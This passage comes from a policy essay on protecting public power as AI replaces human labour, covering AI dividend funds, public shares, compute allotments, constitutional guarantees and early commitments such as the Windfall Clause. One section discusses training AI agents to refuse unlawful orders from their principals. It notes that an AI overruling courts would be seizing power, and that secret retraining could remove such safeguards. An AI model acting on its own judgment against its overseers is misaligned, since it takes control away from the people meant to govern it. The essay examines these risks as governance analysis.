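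A public fund could pay everyone a dividend from AI companies' profits, as the Sanders bill proposes. Drago and Laine point out that Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norwegians don't own individual shares in it and rely on parliament to spend the returns well.

Alaska's fund is a closer model because it has paid residents a dividend from oil wealth every year since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, which left each resident with $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature had no duty to pay any set amount. Alaskans could vote throughout. In 2018 they elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but legislators kept paying less because they needed the money for other spending.

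Boix suggests giving each person some capital at birth, perhaps paid for by a tax on robots. People could spend the returns but not the capital. This would avoid what happened in Russia after 1992, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and many sold theirs cheaply. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid reforms as an example of how sudden economic change can let a few people buy up a country's wealth.

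The public's shares might be safer if they were legally identical to those held by founders and billionaires. A government can cut a citizens' dividend without touching anyone else's property, but canceling the public's ordinary shares would alarm every other shareholder, including some powerful ones.

In 2024, Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a share of computing power to use, sell or donate. In principle, this could give people leverage as well as income, but only if they or institutions they trusted physically controlled the machines. If the public controlled 30 percent of a country's computing power, it could withhold that from a company much as workers withhold labor. A certificate for an hour of computing would not give people the same leverage, because it is worth something only while the data center's operator honors it.

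A constitution can protect some rights from repeal by a simple majority. In the United States, 38 of the 50 states must approve an amendment, so any 13 can block one. An amendment that guaranteed everyone a share of AI income, or forbade the government to collect AI taxes without the legislature's consent, would be very hard to repeal lawfully.

Officials can still ignore a legal right to vote. The Fifteenth Amendment has barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race since 1870. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South, Southern states used violence, literacy tests and poll taxes to keep them from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Southern landowners needed Black workers the whole time, but this economic necessity didn't protect the workers' right to vote either.

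But in 1965, under pressure from the civil rights movement, Congress used its power under the Fifteenth Amendment to pass the Voting Rights Act. A hard-to-repeal rule may therefore be most useful for giving a later movement something to demand, though that movement would still have to be strong enough to win.

**Training AI to refuse.** Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the person in charge orders them to. They worry especially about agents that work for the government, because a perfectly obedient one would carry out orders that many human officials would refuse.

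Training machines to obey the law is the only one of the four proposals that directly replaces the soldiers and officials on whom votes and courts rely. Machines could be more dependable than people, since nobody could bribe them or threaten their families. But they would have to decide what is lawful. When Kuwait's emir suspended parts of the constitution in 2024, a machine trained to obey the law would have had to judge whether the decree was legal. It would protect nobody if it deferred to the ruler's lawyers, but it would be taking power for itself if it overruled the courts.

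Anyone who could secretly retrain the machines could also remove the safeguard, perhaps within hours. It would be safer to require several independent institutions to approve each change and to have human inspectors who could test the result. These requirements would have to cover every capable system in the armed forces, because a plotter needs only enough obedient machines to succeed.

### The case for acting early

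All four proposals are easier to adopt while companies and governments still need people. This is the main argument against Davidson's advice to deal with gradual disempowerment mostly as it happens.

Uncertainty about who will win also makes early bargains cheaper. Suppose five AI companies each have a one-in-five chance of earning $10 trillion, while the other four earn nothing. Before the winner is known, a promise to give away a tenth of its earnings has an expected cost of $200 billion for each company. Once one company has won, the same promise would cost it $1 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a commitment in *The Windfall Clause* (2020).

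But an early promise may not last. In 2019, OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan in court, let it proceed with conditions. Instead of the returns above the limit, the nonprofit got a stake of about 26 percent. A promise that a company can renegotiate as its value rises gives the public much less protection than shares the public already owns.

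Davidson is right that people will understand the problem better later. A law written now could tax the wrong thing or protect an arrangement that turns out to be harmful, and making it hard to repeal would also make it hard to correct. But only some decisions can wait. A public fund could acquire shares now and let future legislatures set the size of its dividend. An army could require its machines to refuse unlawful orders before it settles every detail of how to test them.

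Companies have their own reasons to act early. Prologis got its permits before Trenton's voters could object, and the Port Washington project was under way before voters there demanded a say over tax breaks. If lawmakers wait for more evidence, AI companies can use the time to gain property rights, government contracts and political allies that make later rules harder to impose.
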